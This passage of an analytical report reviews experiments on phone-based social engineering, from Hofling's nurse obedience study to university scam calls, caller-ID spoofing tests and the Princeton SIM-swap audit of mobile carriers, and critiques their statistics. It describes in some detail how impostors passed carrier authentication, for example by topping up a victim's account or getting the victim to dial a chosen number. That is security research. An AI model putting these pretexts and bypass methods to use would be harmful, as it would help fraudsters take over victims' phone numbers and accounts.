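Hofling and colleagues published their experiment in 1966, and *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, on the teaching website Simply Psychology, describes it in detail. A member of the research team phoned nurses on night duty, introduced himself as Dr Smith from the psychiatry department, and asked each nurse to look in the medicine cabinet for a drug called Astroten. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams, but the caller told the nurse to give 20 milligrams to a patient, Mr Jones. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation when he arrived in about ten minutes.

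Astroten was a harmless pill the researchers had invented, and a hidden observer on the ward made sure nobody received it. The observer stopped the trial when the nurse approached the patient with the medication or began to contact another professional, or after ten minutes.

Of the 22 nurses, 21 set off to give the drug. The Wilson interval runs from 78% to 99%, so the compliance rate was clearly high despite the small number of calls. The nurses had good reasons to refuse. They had never met Dr Smith, the hospital did not allow medication orders by phone, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and the dose was double the limit printed on the box. Only one nurse questioned who he was and why he was on the ward.

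The interviews after each call only partly support the popular account, in which nurses knowingly endanger a patient because a doctor tells them to. About half of the 21 nurses who complied had not noticed that the dose was too high. The others had noticed, but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. So roughly ten of the 22 knowingly exceeded the limit on a stranger's word, and about as many failed to take in a label they had just been asked to look at. Both errors are dangerous, and all 21 nurses accepted a phone order they should have refused, but the 95% compliance rate reflects inattention as well as deference to authority.

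The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by phone and became seriously annoyed if a nurse refused. Staff were used to breaking the hospital's written rule. Dr Smith's call may therefore have seemed routine, and a nurse who insisted on the rule would have risked a row with a senior colleague.

His promise to sign the form later may also have helped, by making the dose seem like his responsibility. A 1995 study by Krackow and Blass offers some indirect support for this. According to JoVE, a publisher of scientific and teaching videos, nurses in that study who did not comply with a doctor's order felt more personal responsibility than those who did. But Simply Psychology points out that nobody asked Hofling's nurses about responsibility. Hofling and colleagues also made the same call every time, never testing a caller who had no title or was in no hurry, so their experiment can't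 separate the effect of authority from that of habit, haste, or having no one to ask.

### What nurses thought they would do

The researchers also described the situation to 21 student nurses and 12 graduates at another hospital and asked what they would do. Thirty-one of the 33 said they would refuse. Several of the researchers had also wrongly expected few nurses to comply, according to JoVE.

It is not entirely fair to compare the 33 who were asked what they would do with the 22 nurses who got the call, because most of the 33 were students. All 21 students said they would refuse, as did ten of the 12 graduates. But inexperience doesn't explain the gap, because the graduates alone give a predicted compliance rate of only 17% (interval 5% to 45%), far below the 78% at the bottom of the range for the nurses who got the call.

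The way the researchers asked the question might explain some of the difference. A written scenario probably makes an overdose conspicuous, while about half of the nurses who complied on the ward never noticed it. The people filling in the questionnaire also had no impatient doctor on the line, and they could give the more flattering answer without having to act on it.

More recent work suggests that people underestimate their own obedience even when they know how others behaved. Simply Psychology describes a 2025 study in which Mazzocco and colleagues asked 414 adults about Stanley Milgram's experiments, where an experimenter told participants to give somebody what they believed were electric shocks. The adults expected much less obedience than Milgram had observed, and less from themselves than from others. Half of them were told that 65% of Milgram's participants had gone to the maximum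 shock, but this did not significantly change their predictions for themselves. Surveys that ask employees how they would handle a suspicious call may therefore also underestimate how many would comply.

### A familiar drug and someone to ask

In 1977 Rank and Jacobson published a test closer to ordinary hospital practice. They phoned 18 nurses and again ordered an overdose, but the caller used the name of a real doctor the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, and the nurses were free to consult colleagues. Only two nurses prepared the drug to give it. The Wilson interval for that rate is 3% to 33%, far below the interval for Hofling's nurses, so the small samples can't explain the difference.

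JoVE attributes the difference to the opportunity to discuss the order with others. That may be right, but Rank and Jacobson changed the doctor, the drug and the access to colleagues at once, so their results don't show how much each change contributed.

Familiarity with the drug is a serious rival explanation. A nurse who has given Valium many times would recognise an excessive dose without studying the label, and would know what it could do to the patient. Nobody on Hofling's wards had any experience of Astroten. But recognising the overdose is probably not the whole explanation. Even if every nurse who overlooked the dose in Hofling's experiment would have refused after noticing it, about ten of the 22 (45%) would still have gone ahead, compared with 11% of Rank and Jacobson's nurses. The comparison is rough because the groups are small, but colleagues, or real knowledge of the drug, may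 also have made a difference.

Using a familiar doctor's name could make nurses more or less likely to comply. It makes the caller's authority more believable, but it also gives the nurse a chance to notice that the voice isn't the doctor's.

Large swings of this kind are normal in research on obedience. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of Milgram's experiment, with 740 participants. Overall, 43.6% continued to the maximum shock, but the rate varied widely between versions. It depended partly on the experimenter's legitimacy, the distance between the experimenter and the participant, and whether other people pressed the participant to disobey. Compliance by phone probably varies at least as much, so neither 95% nor 11% is a general rate at which nurses obey a false doctor.

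### When a second opinion helps

Rank and Jacobson's result is encouraging about consultation as a safeguard, but the IRS employees who consulted their managers still gave the auditors what they wanted. The value of consultation probably depends on the second person knowing something that the caller doesn't control. A nurse's colleague could judge the dose from her own knowledge of Valium. An IRS manager who knew only what the employee passed on about a network fault had nothing to check it against, unless he remembered the password rule. His approval added a second authority to the caller's false one, and may well have made the employee feel safer about complying.

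A group won't necessarily catch what one person misses. Simply Psychology reports a 2020 study by Delaloye and colleagues in which 48 hospital teams practised resuscitating a child, and an actor playing a senior doctor gave an incorrect drug order. Half of the teams followed it. They were more likely to do so when team members challenged each other poorly and when the actor behaved more hierarchically. This was a simulation, and the false doctor was physically present, so the 50% isn't a vishing success rate.

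A case from 1986 shows how a second person can make things worse. The Los Angeles Times' *Hospital to Take Extra Steps to Halt Phony Calls* describes a man who rang a hospital in Santa Monica at about 11:30 on a Saturday night, claimed to be a patient's doctor, and ordered insulin. He knew the medical terms and the details of the patient's treatment. The nurse who took the call wrote up the order shortly before the shift changed. Nurses on the next shift gave the insulin, and the patient fell into a coma and nearly died.

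Two sets of nurses handled the order, but only the first heard the caller. The second read the unverified order in a colleague's handwriting, so they had less reason to doubt it. Unlike Hofling's nurses, neither set appears to have broken any rule. California allowed doctors to order medication by phone and sign for it later, usually within 24 hours, and the hospital said its staff had followed state law.

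Some hospitals already called doctors back to confirm such orders. This is a much better check than asking whoever is nearby, as long as the nurse uses a number the hospital already has, not one the caller supplied. In Santa Monica, calling back would have reached the patient's real doctor, who later told police he had never made the original call.

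## Controlled phone experiments on university and bank staff

Several features of the calls changed at once in the IRS audits and the hospital experiments, so it is hard to tell which ones mattered. In a controlled experiment, researchers vary one feature at a time and randomly assign who gets which call. Teams at two universities have done this to test whether warnings protect people and whether the caller ID number matters. A team at a third university used 27 scripts to see what people would reveal, and a fourth team phoned bank employees.

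The people who answered the calls were academics, other university staff, students and bank employees. None of the teams called a help desk or a call centre.

### A program to remove spam

On a Monday during term, four students phoned 48 academics in one building at the University of Twente in the Netherlands and told them that their computers were sending out spam. Bullée, Montoya and colleagues based the call on a common fraud in which the caller claims to work for Microsoft (*Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, 2016). The students gave a name but no job title, so they only implied that they had the authority to fix the computer. They said they had already helped three other people that morning and asked for two or three minutes.

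The academics then had to open a web address, enter their full employee number as a "validation code", save a file, run it, and read out the code that appeared at the end. Bullée explains in *Psychological manipulation*, an article for the British security-threat research centre CREST, that the caller's warning was meant as a favour that the target would want to return.

Bullée and colleagues counted a call as a success only if the person downloaded and installed the program. This definition is strict: an academic who read out the employee number and then stopped would count as a refusal. The program was harmless, but a real one could have given the caller control of the computer. They calculated success rates only among people who answered their phones, so the results are close to success rates per person reached.

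Departmental secretaries had emailed some of the academics a leaflet on how phone scams work and given them a card holder printed with a short reminder to verify requests and report incidents. A third of the potential targets got these two weeks before the calls, a third one week before, and the rest got nothing.

| Warning | Installed the program | Success rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
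| None, or none remembered | 12 of 26 | 46% | 29% to 65% |
| One week earlier | 1 of 11 | 9% | 2% to 38% |
| Two weeks earlier | 6 of 11 | 55% | 28% to 79% |

Bullée and colleagues had only weak evidence for their conclusion that the warning worked and then wore off within a fortnight. If true, the conclusion would matter a great deal to any organisation that trains its staff once a year.

### Did the warning wear off?

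The groups are very small. Bullée and colleagues used a chi-squared test to compare the control group with the people warned a week earlier, and got a p-value of 0.031. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the warning had no effect, and researchers conventionally treat anything below 0.05 as significant. But the chi-squared test is an approximation that becomes unreliable when the expected counts are low. The usual rule of thumb is that they should be at least five, and here only about four of the 11 warned people would be expected to comply if the warning had no effect.

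Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by counting the possible outcomes directly. Thirteen of the 37 people in the two groups complied. If the warning made no difference, chance alone would decide which group those 13 belonged to, and the probability of finding at most one of them among the 11 warned people is

$$\frac{\binom{13}{0}\binom{24}{11}+\binom{13}{1}\binom{24}{10}}{\binom{37}{11}}\approx 0.033$$

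A two-sided test also includes results that are at least as unlikely in the other direction, where the warned people comply unusually often. These add about 0.025, which raises the p-value from 0.031 to about 0.057. That difference matters little, but the result is fragile. If one more of the 11 had installed the program, the p-value would have been about 0.15.

The claim that the warning wore off depends on a different comparison, between one in 11 after one week and six in 11 after two weeks. The p-value for this difference is 0.022 with the chi-squared test and about 0.063 with Fisher's test.

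A more serious problem is that Bullée and colleagues asked people after each call whether they remembered the leaflet or card holder, and counted anyone who didn't as a control. If the people who answered had been spread evenly over the three original groups, there would have been about 16 controls. There were 26, so perhaps ten of them had received a warning and forgotten or ignored it.

Moving people who ignored the leaflet into the control group breaks the random assignment. They may also be less careful on the phone, in which case moving them would raise compliance among the controls and lower it among the warned. Asking about the leaflet after the call could add to the bias, because someone who had just refused because of the leaflet would easily remember it, while someone who had just installed the program might prefer not to mention it. Both effects would exaggerate the benefit of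 the warning. The usual remedy is to compare people by the group they were randomly assigned to, but the published counts don't allow this.

The same bias should have made the two-week group look more resistant, but its members complied slightly more often than the controls. They can't simply have forgotten the leaflet, because Bullée and colleagues had moved everyone who forgot it to another group. If the warning did fade, people must have remembered it when a researcher asked but not during the call.

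The pattern could also come from differences between research groups. Bullée and colleagues randomly assigned whole departments, and the 48 academics came from only nine research groups, which would be about three for each version of the warning. People who work together share habits and talk to each other, so a couple of unusually careful groups could produce the same pattern even if a warning's effect lasted for months.

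Bullée later expanded the telephone sample to 92 people, probably including the original 48, according to the University of Twente's summary of his thesis, *PhD Defence Jan-Willem Bullee* (2017). Of those who had received no warning, 40% complied, compared with 17.2% of those who had received one. This makes it more likely that warnings help, but the benefit looks smaller than before. Compliance fell by a little over half, whereas in the original one-week group it was 80% lower than among the controls.

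The thesis also found no effect from using authority, but this probably tells us little about phone calls. Everyone in the 2016 phone experiment heard the same script, so it could not have tested the effect of authority. The finding probably comes from Bullée's other experiments, one in which strangers visited 162 employees and asked for their office keys, and another that used phishing emails.

In a news release, the University of Twente gave the figure of 162 for the phone calls, but it seems to have confused them with the office visits. The university also reported that every employee interviewed beforehand said they would never install the software. The nurses in Hofling's survey underestimated compliance in much the same way.

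### Warnings that last longer, and warnings nobody thinks of

Experiments on consumers suggest that the effect of a warning can last more than a few days. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* describes a 2003 study by the foundation of AARP, an American organisation for older people. Volunteers phoned 119 people whose names had appeared on fraudsters' call sheets. They warned some, chosen at random, about telemarketing fraud and asked the others about television programmes. Within five days, everyone got a second call with a fraudulent sales pitch, and those who had been warned were significantly less susceptible. The paper also covers a 2014 study by Scheibe and colleagues of 895 past fraud victims.

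According to *Effective forewarning requires central route processing* (Daiku, Kugihara and colleagues, 2020), the mock fraud call in Scheibe's study came a few weeks after the warning, and the warning still helped. This seems inconsistent with a general rule that warnings stop working within two weeks. But the warning may have lasted longer because volunteers gave it by phone rather than in an emailed leaflet, and because they gave it to past fraud victims, who have good reason to listen.

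Daiku and colleagues were interested in why warnings so often fail outside experiments. They cite a Japanese police survey in which 70.7% of scam victims already knew about the method used on them, but 67.4% said it had not occurred to them at the time that they might be being scammed. This suggests that knowing about a trick helps little if the person doesn't think of it during the call.

Daiku and colleagues hid a false warning in an online questionnaire that white text on a black background makes readers gullible and that con artists exploit this. The 162 participants whose data they analysed then saw a white-on-black advertisement for bottled water, and some had to do arithmetic while reading it. Among those who could concentrate, the warning raised the advertisement's average manipulativeness score from 4.20 to 5.01 on a seven-point scale. Among those doing arithmetic, the average was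 4.35 without the warning and 4.47 with it, a negligible difference.

The finding fits the Twente calls quite well, although an advertisement for water is very different from a phone scam and nobody in this experiment lost anything by being fooled. An academic typing in an employee number and looking for a downloaded file, with a stranger waiting on the line, has little attention left for a card holder. Limited attention would also explain how people could remember the leaflet when a researcher asked about it a few minutes later.

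### Students who knew a call was coming

For *A Study of Targeted Telephone Scams Involving Live Attackers* (2021), Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson recruited students at the University of California, Irvine, through posters, class announcements and Facebook. They offered each student a $15 gift card and told them all to expect a scam call within three months. Of the 234 who joined, 48 never answered, despite up to five attempts each. The other 186 got one call each, and 58 (31%) gave the caller the information requested.

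Harris and colleagues expected people to become easier to fool as time passed after the warning. Of the 87 students they called one to two months after the warning, 26 complied (30%). Of the 99 they called two to three months after it, 32 complied (32%). The difference is about 2 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 points lower in the later group to 16 points higher, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable change.

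It also started too late to test the claim from Twente. Nobody got a call in the first month, so a warning that fades within two weeks would have worn off for everyone. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that the warning might have had more effect after, say, a single day. They also had no unwarned group, so their 31% doesn't show whether the warning helped.

### What the students gave away

The calls followed 27 scripts. The caller claimed to be from the registrar's office, the parking office or the IT office, and told one of three stories for that office. For example, a caller posing as registrar's staff might say that someone claiming to be the student had asked to drop all of the student's courses. The caller then asked for one piece of information "for verification purposes" or to check a record.

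| Information requested | Complied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 33 of 44 | 75% |
| Postal address | 17 of 33 | 52% |
| Computer's IP address | 4 of 18 | 22% |
| Car licence plate number | 3 of 16 | 19% |
| Social Security number | 1 of 58 | 2% |
| Driver's licence number | 0 of 17 | 0% |

The overall 31% therefore averages requests for very different kinds of information. A student's email address was usually easy to find in the campus directory, so giving it to a caller claiming to be from the registrar's office was hardly a lapse of judgement. If only Social Security and driver's licence numbers counted, the success rate would fall to one in 75. If the callers had asked for more email addresses and fewer Social Security numbers, the overall rate for the same students could have been 50% or more.

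Some calls also failed for reasons other than the students' caution. Only 62% of the students who heard the parking story owned or had access to a car, so the rest had no licence plate number to give. Harris and colleagues also counted a call as a failure if the student's questions forced the caller well away from the script, whereas a real criminal would have improvised.

The choice of office seemed to matter a great deal. The registrar's story worked on 37 of 85 students (44%) and the IT story on 18 of 51 (35%), but the parking story worked on only three of 50 (6%). Harris and colleagues attribute this to targeting, because every student registers for classes and has a computer account, while many don't drive. That is plausible, but the parking callers also never asked for an email or postal address. The only request common to all three stories was for the Social Security number, which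 one student out of 58 gave. That leaves almost no data to show whether students found the parking office unconvincing or didn't want to answer its questions.

Harris and colleagues published recordings and transcripts of the calls, with personal information removed. In one transcript, a student asks the caller, "So what do you need my IP address for again?" and then provides it anyway. Several IRS employees had also complied despite having doubts.

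### Ten versions of a recorded call

In the automatic-dialler experiment at Arizona State University, Tu and colleagues randomly divided the 3,000 work numbers into ten groups of 300 and called each group with a different version of the recorded message. In the standard version, the phone displayed a Washington, DC number, and a synthetic male voice with an American accent said that the IRS was about to sue. Other versions changed the number, the voice or the story.

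Three versions claimed to come from the university. The university's human resources department objected to the use of its name, so Tu and colleagues invented a "W-2 Administration", named after the US form on which employers report wages. These recordings told staff either that they had to update their tax information before the next payroll or that they had been awarded a bonus.

The counts below use the researchers' "possibly tricked" measure, which leaves out people who keyed in digits but later said the scam hadn't convinced them.

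| Claimed caller and story | Caller ID | Voice | Possibly tricked, of 300 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS, lawsuit | Washington number | Synthetic, male | 2 | 0.7% |
| IRS, lawsuit | Toll-free number | Synthetic, male | 12 | 4.0% |
| IRS, lawsuit | Local number | Synthetic, male | 6 | 2.0% |
| IRS, lawsuit | Washington number | Synthetic, female | 10 | 3.3% |
| IRS, lawsuit | Washington number | Human, male, American accent | 6 | 2.0% |
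| IRS, lawsuit | Washington number | Human, male, Indian accent | 3 | 1.0% |
| IRS, unclaimed refund | Washington number | Synthetic, male | 1 | 0.3% |
| University, payroll | Local number | Synthetic, male | 21 | 7.0% |
| University, payroll | Local number with office name | Synthetic, male | 31 | 10.3% |
| University, bonus | Local number | Synthetic, male | 18 | 6.0% |

These are shares of all numbers dialled, so the rates among people who answered would be much higher. Tu and colleagues did not publish how many people answered each version.

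The clearest result is that calls claiming to come from the university tricked more people than calls claiming to come from the IRS. Tu and colleagues compared two versions of each and found that the university calls succeeded 39 times in 600 and the IRS calls three times in 600, a ratio of 13 to one. This overstates the effect of the claimed organisation, because the university calls showed a local number and those IRS calls showed a Washington one. A fairer comparison uses two calls with the same voice and a local number. The university payroll call without an office name tricked 21 people, and the IRS call tricked six. The ratio falls to 3.5 to one, but a gap this large would still be very unlikely to arise by chance.

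Callers who posed as someone inside the organisation therefore did better than callers who posed as the IRS. In Arizona State University's *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* (2019), most of the people who got tax-related calls and completed the survey said they already knew that the IRS would not phone them like this. IRS impersonation was a well-known fraud by 2017, when Tu and colleagues made the calls. Callers might have done better posing as an agency that fraudsters were less known for impersonating.

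Recorded calls that made threats worked about as often as those that offered money. The threats tricked 23 people out of 600 and the offers tricked 19.

### What the caller ID changed

Tu and colleagues' statistical tests don't establish that caller ID spoofing makes phone scams more effective, although they presented this as their main finding. They called spoofing "an incredibly effective feature in telephone scams" and wrote in their abstract that it had a significant effect. Adam Doupé, one of the researchers, told Arizona State University that people need to learn that caller ID can't be trusted, which is good advice despite the weak evidence for the effect.

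The most direct test is the pair of payroll calls, which were identical except that one displayed the name "W-2 Administration". The call possibly tricked 31 people with the name and 21 without it. Tu and colleagues list this difference as not significant, with a p-value of 0.147 even before correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the name runs from a decrease of about one percentage point to an increase of nearly eight.

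Half of the gap also comes from the survey after the call. Thirty-five people keyed in digits when they saw the name and 30 did so when they didn't, a difference of five. The other five come from the survey, in which nine people in the group without the name said the scam had not convinced them, compared with four in the group with it.

The area code test did reach significance. Twelve people fell for the calls from the toll-free number and two for those from the Washington number, with a p-value of 0.041 after correction for seven tests. But Tu and colleagues had three area codes and chose to test the pair with the largest difference. Counting all three pairs would make nine tests, and the same correction would give about 0.055.

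It is also odd that the Washington number did worse than either the toll-free or the local number, since it fits a call from the IRS and scammers were known to use one for that reason. If the area code had any effect, the benefit didn't come from matching the caller's story.

The staff who explained their decisions were evenly split over the caller ID, which three gave as one reason they believed the call and three as a reason they didn't. All the calls came from outside the university, and its phones put the digits 91 in front of every outside number, so an attentive employee could have told that the call was external.

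The results from the 2015 DEF CON contest and from Arizona may not conflict, because both are compatible with a modest benefit from spoofing caller ID. The coin toss at DEF CON seemed to show that caller ID hardly mattered, but it involved only a dozen callers. The "incredibly effective" result from Arizona rests on differences that may be due to chance.

If there is a difference, the most likely reason is that the contestants were live callers. They could chat, answer questions and invent an excuse for a strange number. The caller ID may matter more with a recording, which can't respond to doubts. Spoofing may also work mainly by getting people to pick up, which would raise a success rate based on numbers dialled even if the people who answered were no easier to fool. Tu and colleagues can't separate these effects without knowing how many people answered.

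A larger experiment could settle much of this, but it would need about 1,100 phone numbers for each version of the call to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 7% to 10.3%. That is nearly four times as many as Tu and colleagues used. The data from Harris and colleagues don't help, because all their calls displayed a genuine campus number.

### Colleagues at a bank

Tu and colleagues name an experiment by Aburrous and colleagues as the closest earlier work to their own. Female colleagues phoned 50 bank employees and tried to get each employee's username and password for personal online banking. Sixteen employees (32%, interval 21% to 46%) gave both, eight gave only the username, and 26 gave nothing. Counting any disclosure as a success would raise the rate to 48%.

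*A Framework for Predicting Phishing Websites Using Neural Networks* (Martin, Anutthamaa and colleagues, 2011) reports the same counts in almost the same words, so the two papers should count as one test of 50 people rather than as a test and a successful replication.

The request was about as serious as the one in the IRS audits, and bank employees should know better than most people why it was dangerous. But the callers had advantages that an outside criminal wouldn't have. They began with friendly conversation and contacted each person three or four times. The 32% is therefore the rate per person after several contacts, and the rate for a single call would presumably be lower.

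The callers also used their real identities. As Tu and colleagues point out, the employees already knew the callers, which makes this closer to an insider attack than to impersonation. Only the reasons for the calls were false, for example that the caller needed to check the account's connection to the web server for maintenance. An employee who looked up the caller's name in the staff directory would have found it. The experiment shows how far people trust colleagues who give a technical excuse, but it is a poor estimate of how often a stranger would succeed by pretending to be a colleague.

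### The cost of asking permission

Asking staff for consent before these calls biases the results, because people then know that a false call is coming. Researchers can avoid this by calling without consent, but ethics boards and employers then limit what the caller can say and what the researchers can record, which introduces a different bias.

Harris and colleagues needed the students' consent because California law requires both parties to agree to a recording. Asking for consent would have put the students on their guard, making the 31% success rate too low for people in ordinary life. Other effects could have raised the rate, so 31% should not be treated as a minimum for unwarned people. The students knew that the scam would come from researchers at their own university, so they may have seen little risk in answering. They had also volunteered for a study of scams, and the most suspicious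 among them may have stopped answering unknown numbers. If the 48 students who never picked up count as refusals, the success rate falls to 25%.

Because Tu and colleagues didn't ask for consent, they couldn't record the digits people entered, and the experiment was disrupted twice. The university's journalism school noticed the calls within three hours and emailed a warning to all its staff, who made up less than 2% of the sample. Complaints then led the ethics board to suspend the experiment for about 12 hours. Since the dialler made all ten kinds of call in random order, these disruptions probably affected the overall success rate more than the comparisons between kinds of call.

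Warned people complied with requests for Social Security numbers less often than unwarned people, as one would expect if a warning helps. At Irvine, one of 58 warned students gave the number to a live caller. At Arizona State, the most successful version of the recorded call apparently got the last four digits from 31 of 300 unwarned staff, even though many of the 300 never answered. But people give out four digits more readily than nine, and two of the Arizona State staff found the call suspicious because a real payroll office would have asked for the whole number.

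## Fifty calls to mobile carriers' customer service

Between May and July 2019, research assistants at Princeton University phoned the customer service lines of five US mobile carriers, posed as customers, and asked staff to move the customer's number to a new SIM card. They succeeded on 39 of 50 calls. *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (Lee, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020) describes the test, one of the few published measurements of how often real call centres make a harmful account change for an impostor.

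In 30 of the 39 swaps, the caller passed the carrier's identity check with a correct answer that an attacker could have arranged to know. In the other nine, staff made the swap although the caller had not answered any question correctly.

### What a SIM swap gives the caller

A SIM card ties a phone to a customer's number. Fierce Wireless' *Researchers identify 5 prepaid carriers as vulnerable to SIM swap fraud* explains that customers need a new card if they lose their phone or buy a phone that takes a different size of card. They can then call the carrier, and customer service assigns their number to the new card.

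In a fraudulent SIM swap, a criminal poses as a customer and gets the carrier to move the customer's number to the criminal's SIM card. The change usually takes no more than two hours and is often instant. The victim's phone then loses service, and the criminal receives their calls and texts.

Those texts often include login codes. Lee and colleagues opened accounts at 145 websites that offered codes by phone, and found 17 where a customer could use text messages both to log in and to reset a forgotten password. At those sites, a criminal who took over the number would not need the password. This is why groups like Scattered Spider want carriers to move a victim's number.

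### A deliberately weak caller

Lee and colleagues invented ten identities and opened 50 prepaid accounts, one for each identity at each of AT&T, T-Mobile, Verizon, Tracfone and US Mobile. The last two are resellers, which sell service on other companies' networks. For at least a week, they made calls and sent texts from each account to build up a history. The research assistants then called customer service from a different phone.

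All the assistants followed the same script. They said their service kept cutting out, the SIM card seemed to be faulty, and they had a new one to try. They then responded to the employee's authentication challenges. If the simulated attacker wouldn't know an answer, the assistants claimed to have forgotten it or gave a wrong one. Commsrisk, a website about risks in the telecoms industry, reports that they could blame a wrong answer on incorrect information given when the account was opened.

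The simulated attacker started with only the victim's name and phone number. He could also add credit to the victim's account through the carrier's ordinary top-up service and trick the victim into calling a number he chose. He did not spoof his caller ID, ask for a manager or buy personal data. Apart from the story about the faulty card, his only tactic was to continue the call after failing a challenge. DEF CON contestants, by comparison, had three weeks to research a company and invent a pretext.

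After each successful call, the researchers put the new card into a second phone and made test calls to confirm that the service had moved, so a success meant a completed takeover of the number. All 50 calls count as attempts because each reached an employee who heard the request.

| Carrier | Swaps, of 10 calls | Caller knew recent phone numbers | Caller knew last payment | Caller passed no challenge | 95% Wilson interval for all swaps |
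|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 72% to 100% |
| T-Mobile | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 72% to 100% |
| Verizon | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 72% to 100% |
| Tracfone | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 31% to 83% |
| US Mobile | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 11% to 60% |
| **All five** | **39 of 50** | **21** | **9** | **9** | **65% to 87%** |

The overall success rate of 78% depends heavily on which carriers the researchers chose. The rate was 100% at the three large carriers and 45% at the two resellers. The interval for all five carriers is too narrow because staff at the same carrier work under the same rules.

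Tracfone's staff let twice as many callers through as US Mobile's, but this is weak evidence of a real difference. If the true rates were equal, there would be about a 37% chance of a gap at least this large (Fisher's exact test).

### Thirty correct answers

At the three large carriers, staff accepted knowledge of recent calls or of the last payment as proof of identity. An attacker can pass either check without discovering any private information, because he can create the call or payment records.

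The payment challenge is the easier of the two to pass. The carriers allowed anyone to add credit to an account without proof of identity, so an attacker could buy a refill card in a shop, use it on the victim's account, and then know the date and amount of the latest payment. Eight of the ten AT&T swaps succeeded this way, as did one at Verizon.

When staff used call records to verify a caller, they usually asked for numbers that the customer had recently dialled. T-Mobile wanted only the last four digits of one such number, while Verizon wanted two numbers in full. An attacker could get the victim to ring a number the attacker knows, perhaps by leaving a message that asks for a call back. On four occasions staff accepted the number of an incoming call instead, so an attacker would only have to ring the victim first.

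The large carriers also had better challenges. All three could ask for a PIN or password and always did so first. But a caller who failed one challenge could try another, and one right answer was enough. On all ten T-Mobile calls, staff asked for the PIN, then a one-time code sent to the customer, then a recently dialled number. The simulated attacker failed the first two and passed the third. The PIN therefore added almost no protection against an attacker who claimed to have forgotten it.

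Ten employees who ask the same questions in the same order are almost certainly following a procedure. They may have done their jobs well by the carrier's standards, since they asked for proof and received an answer that the carrier accepted. A more suspicious employee might have refused, but a low success rate against such a procedure would mean that staff were breaking the rules. An employee who followed the procedure would have made the swap, and so would an AI agent with the same instructions and account tools.

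Lee and colleagues had to infer the rules from the calls, so they couldn't always tell whether an employee was following procedure or using discretion. Staff who accepted an incoming number, for example, may have been using their own judgement. One AT&T employee gave away the month of the account's activation and of its last payment, let the caller guess the day several times, and said whether each guess was getting closer.

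### Nine swaps without a correct answer

Tracfone and US Mobile relied on facts that the simulated attacker did not know and could not arrange, such as a street address, an email address or a device's serial number. All 20 calls would have failed if staff had followed the procedure, but nine succeeded.

Narayanan and Lee (2022) recall in *Security policy audits*, a later essay about this and similar projects, that some employees forgot to authenticate the caller and others went ahead after the caller had failed authentication. They blame poor training, so "lapse" may be a little unfair to the employees. Still, the result depended on who answered the phone. One caller could fail and another succeed with the same story at the same carrier, though this never happened at the three large carriers.

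These nine lapses are best measured against the 20 calls to the two resellers, which gives a rate of 45% (Wilson interval 26% to 66%). Dividing by all 50 calls would give 18%, but staff at the large carriers had little opportunity to lapse, because the caller always passed a challenge in the end. Nobody knows how they would have handled harder challenges, so one can't assume that removing the weak ones would have cut the overall success rate from 78% to 18%. If they had then lapsed as often as the resellers' staff, it would have fallen only to 45%.

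Staff could also make these swaps because the carriers' computer systems allowed them. Lee and colleagues concluded that the back-end systems, which carry out account changes, did not require the caller to pass a challenge first, so only the employee's memory and judgement could prevent a swap.

A system could instead check the code itself. The employee would type in the code the caller read out, and the system would move the number only if the code was correct, even if the employee was forgetful, sympathetic or corrupt. A block that enforced the resellers' own rules would have stopped all nine of these swaps. A similar block at the large carriers would have stopped none of the other 30, because the callers gave answers that those carriers' rules accepted.

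### Hints

Staff who refused the swap sometimes still gave the caller account information. At US Mobile, employees disclosed the billing address on three calls, part of it on one, part of the email address on one, and parts of both on three more. If these were all separate calls, staff leaked something on eight out of ten. A Tracfone employee gave out the dates on which service had started and would expire, although Tracfone did not use either date to verify callers.

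The employees usually meant these details as hints, and said they would authenticate the caller once he remembered the rest. They could give hints because their screens showed the right answers before the caller had proved who he was. Lee and colleagues recommended hiding account details from staff until the caller has passed authentication. They also recommended better training, but warned that training alone would not be enough.

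A count of completed swaps doesn't include this damage. The researchers recorded seven failed attempts at US Mobile, but a criminal who learned part of an address on one call could use it on the next. Even without such a hint, three independent calls at US Mobile's 30% success rate would give the criminal about a 66% chance of getting the number.

### Is 78% a lower bound?

Lee and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on real attackers' success rate, because many criminals would know more and try harder. Anyone who had bought the victim's address and date of birth, for example, could have answered some of the questions that the assistants couldn't answer when they called the resellers. Repeated calls, spoofed numbers and a persuasive manner might also have helped.

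The weak point in this argument is the call records. The researchers owned the accounts, and the same assistant played both attacker and victim, so they never had to trick anybody into dialling a number. A real attacker would. Of the 21 swaps that went through on recent phone numbers, four apparently relied on incoming calls, which leaves 17 that needed the victim's unwitting help. Suppose that only half of the victims had taken the bait and that the attacker had no other way in. The overall success rate would then have been

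$$\frac{22+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 17}{50}\approx 61\%$$

The 78% is therefore a plausible lower bound for an attacker who has already prepared the answers, but not for one who knows only a name and a phone number.

The researchers used their own accounts so that they could complete real swaps without harming a customer. These accounts were only weeks old and had little history, which could have made staff either more or less careful. The researchers did not record the calls, so nobody else can check how they classified what staff did.

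The researchers chose prepaid accounts because these require no credit check, which made it easy to open 50. Prepaid accounts made up 21% of US mobile connections in late 2019, or about 77 million. Most other customers had postpaid contracts. The researchers could open only one postpaid account at each of the three large carriers, in their own names. Their three calls about these accounts, made in December 2019, were far too few to give a success rate, but they concluded "very tentatively" that some carriers may have protected postpaid customers better. AT&T still used recently dialled numbers as one of its challenges.

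The 78% comes from prepared callers testing prepaid accounts at five companies. The researchers had no sample of criminals' attempts, many of which may involve postpaid customers or bribed employees. Many people nonetheless read the figure as a fact about SIM-swap fraud in general. Computer Weekly made this mistake in its headline, *Four-fifths of SIM-swap fraud attempts successful*. So did Jessica Rosenworcel, then acting chair of the US communications regulator, whom Lee and colleagues' website quotes as saying that "four out of five SIM swap attempts in the United States are successful".

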